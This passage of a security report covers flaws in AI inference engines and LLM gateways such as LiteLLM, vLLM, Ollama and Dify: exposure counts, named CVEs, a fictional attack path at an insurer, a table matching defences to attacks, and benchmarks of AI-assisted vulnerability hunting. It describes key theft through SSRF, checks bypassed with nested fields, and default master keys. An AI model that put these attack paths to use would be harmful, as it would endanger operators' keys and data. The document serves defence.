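| Mysterium VPN | September 2026 | AI endpoints | 36,769 |
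| AI Productivity | Not given | Open Ollama servers | 25,000 |

The September total is about a ninth of the academic one from the year before, but the two counts measure different things, so the gap isn't evidence that exposure fell. Hou and colleagues include 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, a general programming tool, and 15,219 copies of ComfyUI, which people mostly use to generate images. They also count entries in FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and one machine can have many entries. In their data, 6,206 entries under one domain name lead to two IP addresses. Decoys inflate the totals too, since a good decoy looks like a real server.

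Entries also go out of date. When Wang and colleagues contacted the services that FOFA listed, only 18% responded, and for Ollama only 8,103 of 100,706, or 8%. Yet 309 of the 384 Ollama servers that Hou and colleagues sampled, or 80%, answered at least one request without a login. The gap is hard to explain, because the two papers share two authors and both teams used the same search engine. One team may have probed fresher entries. If Cyera's 300,000 are also index entries, 8% would give 24,000 live servers and 80% would give 240,000. The lower figure is close to AI Productivity's 25,000, but that may be a coincidence.

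The 2% figure also needs careful interpretation. With HTTP authentication, a server normally refuses a request until the caller supplies credentials. Dify and similar programs instead show everyone a login page that asks for a password, so a scan that checks only the first response would record them as open. The lack of HTTP authentication is more worrying for an engine such as Ollama, which has no login page.

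Wang and colleagues found that 45.6% of the 63,243 live services ran a version with at least one remotely exploitable flaw. The share was 55% for Dify and 68% for Ollama. But they inferred this from version numbers, which don't show whether the affected feature is enabled. By this method, a vLLM server running a text-only model would count as vulnerable to the video attack, even though the attack can't work there.

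A direct test is better, if the test is sound. The attack on Ollama's memory needs the functions for creating and pushing models, and Hou and colleagues got responses from them on 9% and 54% of the sampled servers, respectively. If those figures are right, at most one server in 11 was open to the attack. But the 9% is probably too low, because some of the test requests were probably malformed. The function that reports Ollama's version responded on only 2% of the servers. Hou and colleagues attribute this to hardening, which seems unlikely because Wang and colleagues used the same function to read the versions of Ollama servers.

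Running a fully patched version doesn't guarantee that a server is safe either. If an Ollama server accepts requests from anyone, a stranger can use its GPU or delete its models without exploiting any flaw. Internet scans also miss servers that an attacker can reach only from inside the internal network.

### LiteLLM and the keys in one place

The damage also depends on what a program holds. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a single server that receives all of a company's model requests and forwards each to OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider. It stores the API keys for all these providers, manages users' permissions and tracks spending. According to *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), a report from the security company Wiz, about a third of cloud environments contain LiteLLM.

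In October 2026 the security company Check Point described two flaws in LiteLLM that let anyone with an account take over the gateway or steal its keys. In the first, the function that changes the gateway's configuration didn't check that the caller was an administrator (NVD, *CVE-2026-35029*). *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that even a read-only user could read the server's files, replace the administrators' credentials and make the gateway download and run code. Version 1.83.0 fixed the flaw by restricting the function to administrators (OSV, *PYSEC-2026-2597*, 2026).

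The second flaw, CVE-2026-59823, is an SSRF that redirected the gateway's outgoing requests to the attacker. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) lists 1.83.9 as the version with both fixes.

Both flaws are ordinary web bugs, and Dify has had each kind. The SSRF flaws in Dify's tool import were "blind", so an attacker learned fairly little from them, but LiteLLM's outgoing requests carry a provider's key, and an attacker who redirects one receives the key. If the company's chatbots, coding tools and research scripts all use the gateway, a flaw in it affects them all.

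LiteLLM wasn't among the eight cases, but it repeats most of their patterns. OSV's *CVE-2024-6587* (2024) describes an earlier SSRF that let a caller choose where the gateway sent a request containing its OpenAI key. The developers added a check. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* explains that the check examined only the outermost level of a request, so attackers could put the address one level deeper and use a function that tests whether a model's settings work.

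Between 7 April and 1 June 2026, Zenity Labs recorded 2,721 attack requests on its decoys. All but 17 used the connection test, and only 16 used the function that the 2024 fix protected. Version 1.83.14, released on 27 April, blocked this theft when Zenity tested it. But OffSeq's *CVE-2026-84377* describes another flaw caused by checks that missed nested fields, which again exposed the providers' keys.

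LiteLLM also has a flaw with a misleading severity score. Administrators can add Python code to screen prompts and answers. LiteLLM checked this code when they tested it, but not when they put it into use. OSV's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) scores the flaw at only 2.1, partly because the attacker must already be an administrator. However, Shriki found that 9.6% of 3,074 public LiteLLM servers accepted the master key from the documentation or required no key. On those roughly 295 servers, any visitor could act as an administrator and run code.

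Attackers have also used CVE-2026-59822, which is in the part of LiteLLM that connects models to outside tools. OSV's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) describes how a made-up login token could get past its authentication. Shriki reports that the flaw was used against Wiz's decoys and is listed in the KEV catalog. With LiteLLM added to the table, both programs with confirmed attacks store many keys and can be taken over without any knowledge of memory. Two programs are a small sample, but attackers who want to steal keys would have reason to prefer such programs.

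New flaws keep appearing. OffSeq's entry on CVE-2026-145672, published on 6 December 2026, describes a flaw that lets outsiders read files without logging in. Nobody seems sure how many installations are at risk. In articles published ten minutes apart, Palmer gives LiteLLM almost 100,000 downloads a month and Woollacott gives it 97 million. One figure is probably wrong by a factor of about a thousand, and neither measures the number of servers.

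The same concentration exists at LiteLLM's developer. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), an account by a company engineer, traces an attack to a master key accidentally published in May and never revoked. On 10 October an intruder used the key to enter an internal tool, where they found a token with full control of the company's GitHub projects. They then searched other internal systems, mainly for model providers' API tokens. On 21 October they published a malicious version of LiteLLM through the company's own release system, and the company took almost three hours to remove every copy from its public registries.

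## Which defences would have stopped which attacks

The intruder at LiteLLM's developer started with one leaked key and eventually reached the release system. A sequence of steps like this, from first access to the attacker's target, is called an attack path. A company that runs several AI programs side by side has many possible attack paths, and no single control blocks them all.

### From one password to the claims archive

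Marlow, a fictional insurance company, builds its staff chatbots on Dify. Dify sends requests to vLLM on two GPU servers, which share KV caches through LMCache. A research team also runs llama.cpp workers on three desktop computers. All these machines are on one internal network, and Marlow is months behind on updates. The GPU servers load their models from the company's cloud storage, using a key that also gives access to the archive of insurance claims.

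An outsider who has bought an employee's Dify password might take this path:

| Step | What the attacker does | What would break the path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logs in to Dify | A second login factor |
| 2 | Uploads a document that exploits an outdated parser, and runs code in Dify's API service | A current parser, or one in a sandbox |
| 3 | Reads Dify's documents and its keys for model providers | Very little; spending limits on the keys reduce the bill |
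| 4 | Connects to the cache service or a llama.cpp worker and runs code there | A firewall between Dify and these machines, or fixed versions |
| 5 | Finds the storage key on a GPU server | A key that opens only the folder of models |
| 6 | Sends the key out and downloads the archive from elsewhere | A block on unknown addresses, or a key that works only from Marlow's network |

Nobody has published an attack that follows the whole path. Step 2 is the most speculative, since Shani and Zaban showed no working attack on Dify's PDF reader. The attacker would need that step or something equally strong, because an SSRF flaw in Dify usually lets an attacker send only web requests, while the cache service and the llama.cpp workers use their own protocols.

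Controls that stop the attack early protect more, because by step 3 the attacker already has everything Dify holds. Some attack paths are also much shorter. For example, Dify's tracing flaw would have let the attacker collect every new conversation straight after logging in, and Marlow's firewall would not have prevented it.

### Which control stops what

In this table, an outsider is someone with no account and no foothold on the internal network.

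| Case | Login and private network | Switching the feature off | Sandbox | Limits on outgoing connections | Fast patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp's RPC server | Stops outsiders | Stops it | Limits damage | Limits theft | Stops known flaws |
| Malicious GGUF file in llama.cpp | No help | Not possible | Limits damage | Limits theft | Stops known flaws |
| Ollama's memory leak | Stops outsiders | Stops it, if a proxy blocks model creation | No help | Stops the theft | Stops it |
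| llama-server's idle unloading | Stops outsiders | Stops it | Limits damage | Limits theft | No confirmed fix |
| vLLM's video decoder | Stops outsiders, with a gateway | Stops it, if the model is text-only | Limits damage | Limits theft | Stops it |
| Code in model repositories | No help | The switch itself failed | Limits damage | Limits theft | Stops known flaws |
| Pickle in cluster messages | Stops outsiders | Stops some | Limits damage | Limits theft | Stops most |
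| Timing leak in shared caches | No help against other users | Stops it, at a cost in speed | No help | No help | No help |
| Dify's missing tenant checks | Little help | Little help | No help | No help | Stops known flaws |
| Langflow | Stops outsiders, if auto-login is off | Stops some | Limits damage | Limits theft | Too late for some flaws |

### Logins, private networks and unused features

Blocking unauthorized access to the port stops more of these attacks than any other control, and it requires a gateway and some firewall rules. Yet few operators seem to do it. Only 2% of the exposed endpoints that Paganini reports had HTTP authentication, though that figure doesn't count servers with a login page.

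vLLM's security guide tells operators to block every incoming connection except those to the main web port, and to put a gateway in front that permits a short list of functions and refuses the rest. A list of permitted functions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because plugins can add new functions that the API key doesn't cover. The firewall matters even on a single machine, since PyTorch may open a socket on all network interfaces there too. vLLM also has an optional second interface, using the gRPC protocol, with no login or encryption at all.

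llama.cpp's policy rules out both the RPC server and llama-server on untrusted networks. Tokarev and Itach are less strict and would accept llama-server behind a proxy that authenticates callers, which is more realistic for a company that wants to use it.

At Marlow, the Dify server needs to reach only the gateway, and the llama.cpp workers need to reach only each other and the machine that directs them. Two firewall rules enforcing these limits would break the path at step 4. They wouldn't help against a model file that Marlow's own staff bring inside, or against an attacker who already controls a GPU server. vLLM's developers treat a Ray cluster as one zone of trust, in which anyone who can submit work can run code on every machine.

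Switching off a feature that nobody uses has no downside. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) scores a flaw in SGLang's backup feature at 9.1, but the attack works only "when the feature is enabled and the service is reachable". It can be hard to know which features are on, since SGLang's image-generation server started a vulnerable socket automatically. Marlow's researchers may also have a good reason to use RPC, and would then need the firewall.

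### Checked models and sandboxes

Marlow could load models only from publishers it knows, and only in formats that carry no code, such as safetensors, which stores tensors and a little descriptive text. This would have stopped attacks through the three vLLM flaws that ran a model's own Python and through the SGLang template flaw. It would not stop attacks sent in user requests. Some good models need custom code, so Marlow would have to read that code or do without the model.

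Checking downloads isn't enough either, because vLLM also loads compiled code and other files from its cache folders without verifying them. Some of these files are in formats that can run code when loaded. Anyone who can write to the cache folders may therefore be able to take over the server, so vLLM's guide says to keep the folders private to the vLLM process.

llama.cpp's policy recommends running untrusted models in a sandbox, on the grounds that there is no reliable way to detect malicious ones. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* offers a more useful idea for video. Developers can either sandbox the model or convert complicated input into a simple, safe format before it reaches the process that holds the model.

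Isolating the decoder in vLLM would mean using a small separate program, with no keys or network access, to decode the video and pass on plain pixels. An attacker who exploited a decoder flaw would then control only that program, which would contain only the attacker's own video. The pixels would have to be copied between programs. A frame of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes 3 MB at three bytes per pixel, so 32 frames take 96 MB per request. That seems small next to the memory a GPU server already uses. Shani and Zaban recommend the same isolation for Dify's document parsers, and it would block Marlow's attack path at step 2.

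A sandbox doesn't protect the data inside it. If Ollama had run in a container, the chats would have been in there with the flaw, and an attacker who exploited it could still have reached them. A container also isn't necessarily a sandbox, though many people treat it as one. LMCache's official containers ran as root, and code running in a container can read any company keys passed to it as environment variables.

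### Keys and outgoing connections

vLLM copies most of the main process's environment variables to its Ray workers. Operators can list variables that it should not copy, or fetch credentials from a secrets manager (a service that hands out passwords and keys on request) so that they never enter the environment. But vLLM's developers concede that holding back variables isn't a real barrier by itself, since someone with access to the cluster can run code on the main machine and read them there.

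Limiting what a key can do is a better protection. If Marlow's storage key could only read the folder of models, an attacker who stole it would get only models, many of which anyone can download. Short lifetimes also help. A key that expires after an hour is useless to someone who buys it from a thief the next week, but an intruder who is still on the server can collect the next one. Both measures take work to set up, and a failed renewal can stop the chatbot.

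Limits on outgoing connections would have stopped Ollama's leak at the last step, when the server sent the stolen memory to the attacker's registry. They also protect internal services from SSRF. Arghire (2026) reports in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that in August 2026 attackers were stealing credentials through an SSRF flaw in MLflow, a platform for tracking machine-learning experiments. Blocking a server's requests to internal addresses can stop this kind of theft even when the flaw is unknown.

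How practical such limits are depends on the program. A gateway like LiteLLM contacts only a few model providers, so its list of permitted addresses is short. vLLM can restrict media links to named sites, and its guide also recommends turning off redirects so that a permitted site can't redirect the server to a forbidden address. The guide's example permits github.com, where anyone can publish a file, so that list protects the internal network but doesn't stop a malicious video from reaching the decoder.

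Dify's outbound connections are hard to restrict because its users expect it to contact almost any server. Even a strict list of permitted addresses would not have stopped the tracing attack if Marlow used LangSmith itself, because the list would have to include LangSmith's address and the attacker could have an account there too.

### A separate engine for each tenant

vLLM's guide is blunt about tenants who share a server. It says that cache salts reduce certain risks but "are not an isolation boundary", and recommends a separate vLLM instance for each tenant that needs isolation. This is the only measure here that deals with both the timing leak and the scheduling faults that GRIEF found. It's also the most expensive, since every instance needs its own copy of the weights. Marlow could reasonably give the claims department its own engine and let everyone else share.

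Where tenants do share, each tenant's salt should be a long random secret, because an attacker who can guess the salt can keep guessing that tenant's prompts. A salt made from the department's name would be nearly useless. The gateway should set the salt itself instead of accepting one from the client.

To save time, a client can label an image with an identifier it chooses, and vLLM then looks up the identifier instead of examining the image. If two clients use the label "scan1" for different pictures, the second client gets an answer about the first client's picture. This can happen by accident, or on purpose if someone learns another user's identifier. The salt separates entries in the prefix cache, but vLLM's guide doesn't describe it as separating the two other caches that use these identifiers. The gateway should therefore either remove the identifiers or add the tenant's name to each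 one.

### Detection and fast patching

Runtime detection means watching a running server for suspicious behaviour. Sysdig lists rules that would have caught the attackers on its Langflow decoys. These rules raise an alert when, for example, a program reads a password file, downloads a script straight into a command shell or looks up a domain that attack tools use. They also work for new flaws, because they detect what intruders do after breaking in.

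They are poorly suited to several of the other attacks. Previewing another tenant's document in Dify looks like normal server activity, and timing attacks consist of valid requests. Even on Langflow, legitimate components read files and contact other servers, so the operator has to expect false alarms. An intruder can copy environment variables in seconds, so unless the software blocks the action automatically, an alarm is useful mostly for identifying which keys to cancel.

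Patching stops attacks on most of the known flaws in the table, but until a fix is released and installed, only the other controls help. For the Langflow flaw that Sysdig recorded, the first official release with the fix came 28 days after GitHub's database published the advisory on 17 March 2026. A company that then took the typical 20 days to install it would have been exposed for about seven weeks, and attacks began within the first few days.

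New versions can also introduce flaws. The empty-tensor flaw that Faisal describes came with a later build of llama.cpp's RPC server, and LMCache's flaw, according to OffSeq, also arrived in an update, so somewhat older versions had neither. Updating is still better, because old versions have more known flaws, but an up-to-date server also needs a firewall.

A scanner might not detect that Marlow's Dify installation is out of date, because many scanners don't recognise Dify's own code inside a container image. With only one installation, Marlow could record the version and compare it with Dify's advisories every week. Anyone running vLLM needs a similar regular check for libraries bundled inside other libraries, such as vLLM's copy of FFmpeg.

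### What maintainers can do

Operators can only work around these flaws, but developers could remove a cause that many of them share. In the RPC server, a tensor with no buffer skipped the bounds check (summarised in Vulners' *CVE-2026-34159 llama.cpp*), and eight months later a tensor with no elements did too. Developers could require every command to use one function that takes a tensor description and returns either a checked range of memory or nothing. A programmer adding a command then could not forget the check. Similarly, the function that runs a model's own Python code should check the user's setting itself, so that no caller can skip the check.

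When llama.cpp's developers first rejected tensors without buffers, they broke legitimate users' set-ups. A central check therefore needs to be tested with real multi-machine models as well as hostile input.

Fuzzing suits parsers and protocols. Rohlf needed only small changes to fuzz the RPC server, because its main loop reads from a connection that doesn't have to be a network, so the fuzzer could send it messages inside a single program. Testing messages one at a time would still miss the use-after-free in the stored graph, which required several commands in a certain order. Finding faults that depend on overlapping requests requires a fuzzer that varies the timing, like the one Zhao and colleagues built.

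A memory-safe language would have turned most of the GGUF overflows into error messages. The GGUF parser is small enough to rewrite in one, unlike FFmpeg and the GPU code. Ollama's loader was already written in Go, but it still leaked memory through the one part that switched off Go's protections. The choice of language would have made no difference to the flaws in Dify's tenant checks.

Safe defaults may be the easiest improvement. vLLM now refuses requests that change how it processes images or video, unless the operator has declared all clients trustworthy. The next default to change is probably Langflow's auto-login, because attackers actively target Langflow and the setting bypasses the login that several fixes rely on.

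Under Chromium's guidelines, developers should also assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output. Engine developers have sometimes ignored this rule. An engine has to parse the output, for instance to find out which tool the model is calling. vLLM's parser for one coding model, Qwen3 Coder, passed parts of the output to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code (CVE-2025-9141).

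### AI-assisted auditing

Kane (2026), in *LLMs could control their host machines by exploiting inference engines*, reports that Google's Gemini automatically reviewed the change and flagged that mistake as a critical flaw. vLLM's lead maintainer merged the change anyway "to unblock model usage", so better detection would not have helped.

OpenAI's o4-mini sped up Rohlf's 2025 audit of the RPC server a good deal but missed even obvious flaws.

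The most careful test from 2026 is in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, by Dong, Chen and colleagues. They began with 251 published flaws in AI software and found the same kinds recurring across projects. For example, SSRF through an attacker-supplied address accounted for 11 flaws in seven projects. Their system, INFRASCOPE, therefore starts from a known flaw and searches other projects for similar ones. One AI agent describes what the attacker controls and which check is missing, a second searches another project for code that does a similar job to the flawed code, and a third tries to confirm each suspected flaw, where possible by running a test in an isolated container.

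The researchers gave the tool eight known flaws and 20 projects, including Dify and Langflow. They compared it with the coding agent Claude Code and with Vulnhalla, which uses a language model to filter the results of a conventional code scanner.

| Tool | Flaws reported | Real flaws among them | Share of reports that were real | Share of the 69 real flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFRASCOPE | 31 | 24 | 77% | 35% |
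| Claude Code | 64 | 25 | 39% | 36% |
| Vulnhalla | 26 | 10 | 38% | 14% |

INFRASCOPE found about as many flaws as Claude Code, with far fewer false reports and a seventh of the tokens. Together, the three tools reported at most 59 of the 69 flaws, even assuming they never found the same one, so at least ten were missed by all three. The 69 don't include flaws that no tool raised as a candidate.

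Most of INFRASCOPE's false reports concerned features that run code on purpose, such as a notebook in which authorised users type programs. As with Langflow, the code alone doesn't show who is supposed to be able to run it. INFRASCOPE missed real flaws mainly because it searched only for close relatives of the known flaw, while the other tools searched for anything of the same type. It also missed some because it stopped after three rounds of inspection per project. When the researchers allowed more rounds, it found the missing flaws in one speech program after the eighth, at about three times the cost.

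The system found more than 20 new flaws across this test and a separate study of the agent program OpenClaw. Developers had acknowledged 11 of them, and four had CVE numbers. The system ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model well behind the best of late 2026, so current models would probably do better. However, the 20 projects tested did not include llama.cpp, vLLM or SGLang, and the test covered injection, SSRF and deserialization but no memory-safety bugs. It therefore provides little evidence about whether AI would have found the GGUF overflows.

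Outside the benchmarks, results depend heavily on who checks them. Shriki and a colleague at Wiz had Claude Code search LiteLLM for places where user input might run as code. They tested the findings themselves, and one of the resulting flaws was serious enough that attackers used it. The Hermes Agent audit of GGUF parsers was published the same day the agent made its findings, and it was mostly a list of possible crashes.

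Checking reported vulnerabilities now takes more effort than finding them. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a November test in which the security company Echo used Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 to look for vulnerabilities in three widely used general-purpose libraries, none of them an inference engine. The models produced 446 reports, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct issues by removing duplicates and false alarms. The models rated 55 of these issues high or critical, and 31 kept that rating after testing.

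Running all three models cost about $355, or roughly $3 per issue. Only one of the 121 issues appeared in all three models' results, and 100 appeared in only one model's. A clean report from a single model is therefore weak evidence that code is safe, and an attacker using a different model may find issues that the maintainers' model missed. Running several models is cheap, but it also gives volunteers on a project like llama.cpp several times as many reports to check.
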